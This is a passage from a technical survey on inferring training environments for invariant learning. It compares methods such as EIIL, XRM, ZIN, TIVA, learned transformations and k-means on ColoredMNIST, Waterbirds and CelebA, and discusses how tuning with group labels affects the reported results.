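Splitting the data at random was hardly better than pooling it. Assigning examples to environments by loss usually worked almost as well as using the true environments, and the inferred labels converged to the true ones. Errors were usually lowest when the assumed number of environments was correct, but assuming too many did little harm.

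Trajectories suit this approach because each one contains many observations of how the state relates to its rate of change. A coloured digit has only one label, which can fit several rules at once, as in the earlier HRM example. In EDNIL, Huang and colleagues limit the effect of uncertain assignments by giving less weight to environments whose examples have low assignment probabilities.

The trajectory method also has a different goal from invariant learning. It keeps a separate set of parameters for each environment and uses the start of a new trajectory to choose which set to use, so it does not need to discard unstable relations.

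### Environments along a continuous range

Environments can also form a continuous range. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, create them by transforming the training data. For ColoredMNIST, a parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of digits whose colour does not match their label. The method learns a distribution $\Pi$ over $\gamma$ together with the model parameters $\theta$:

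$$\min_{\theta,\,\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma \sim \Pi}\left[R^{\gamma}(\theta)\right] + \eta\, P(\theta; \Pi) + \beta\, \text{KL}(\Pi \,\|\, \Pi_0)$$

$R^\gamma$ is the loss on data transformed with $\gamma$, and $P$ is a penalty such as IRMv1, averaged over $\Pi$. The last term measures how far $\Pi$ is from a fixed distribution $\Pi_0$, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are weights. EIIL and ZIN choose environments that make the penalty large, but this method chooses $\Pi$ to make the whole objective small. Without the last term, $\Pi$ could concentrate on a single easy environment.

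On ColoredMNIST, the method reached 72.3%, compared with 66.8% for IRM with the original environments. Removing the last term lowered accuracy to 67.5%. The learned distribution had a mean of about 0.35, so colour matched the label in about 65% of the transformed digits, while shape matched it in 75%. ERM trained on such data would also rely on shape more than colour, so the recolouring may explain much of the gain.

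Anyone who recolours the digits must already suspect that colour is spurious, so they are supplying knowledge that the pooled data lack. On a dataset of rotated digits, the method reached 94.2%, compared with 65.8% for IRM, but it could generate all five test angles during training, while IRM trained on only two. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-18, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% with or without the learned distribution.

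### How the splits compare with k-means

| Split | Main assumption | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | The largest differences between features reflect a change in conditions | Extracting features, choosing K | Clusters follow the class or something irrelevant, or each contains one value of the spurious feature |
| EIIL | The reference model relies on the spurious feature | A reference model, choosing when to stop | The final model avoids the invariant feature |
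| XRM | Networks learn the spurious feature first | About as much as one ERM run | The final model avoids a simple invariant feature |
| ZIN | Side information reveals changes in the spurious relation only | Collecting and checking the information | Spurious features that do not vary with it remain |
| TIVA | Attributes independent of the label leave the invariant relation stable | Finding the attributes | A combination of features passes the test but makes an invariant feature look unstable |
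| Prediction loss | Each environment has its own rule, which an example can reveal | Repeated fitting of several models | Several groupings fit the labels equally well |
| Learned transformations | Someone can describe how conditions change | Several transformed versions of each batch | The transformations leave the real shortcut intact |

Methods that split data without group labels may still use those labels to choose their settings. Creager and colleagues tuned every method on CivilComments by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. In the results listed by Pezeshki and colleagues, EIIL's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA without such labels. Both lower figures are below the ERM results in the same comparison (66.4% and 54.3%), although the EIIL figures come from other papers. XRM's results required no group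 labels for tuning. Lin and colleagues and Tan and colleagues do not say in their main text whether they used any.

Without group labels for validation, GEORGE did better than EIIL on both datasets (76.2% and 53.7%). In that setting, GEORGE also relied on the reference model's errors, so this comparison is mostly between two ways of using errors.

None of the papers that proposed the other splits in the table compares them with k-means environments. Liao and colleagues tested both k-means and EIIL, and on their ColoredMNIST k-means performed about as well as ERM, while EIIL did far worse. With a flexible model, useless clusters tend to leave the result close to ERM's, but a split by errors can make the final model discard the feature it should use.
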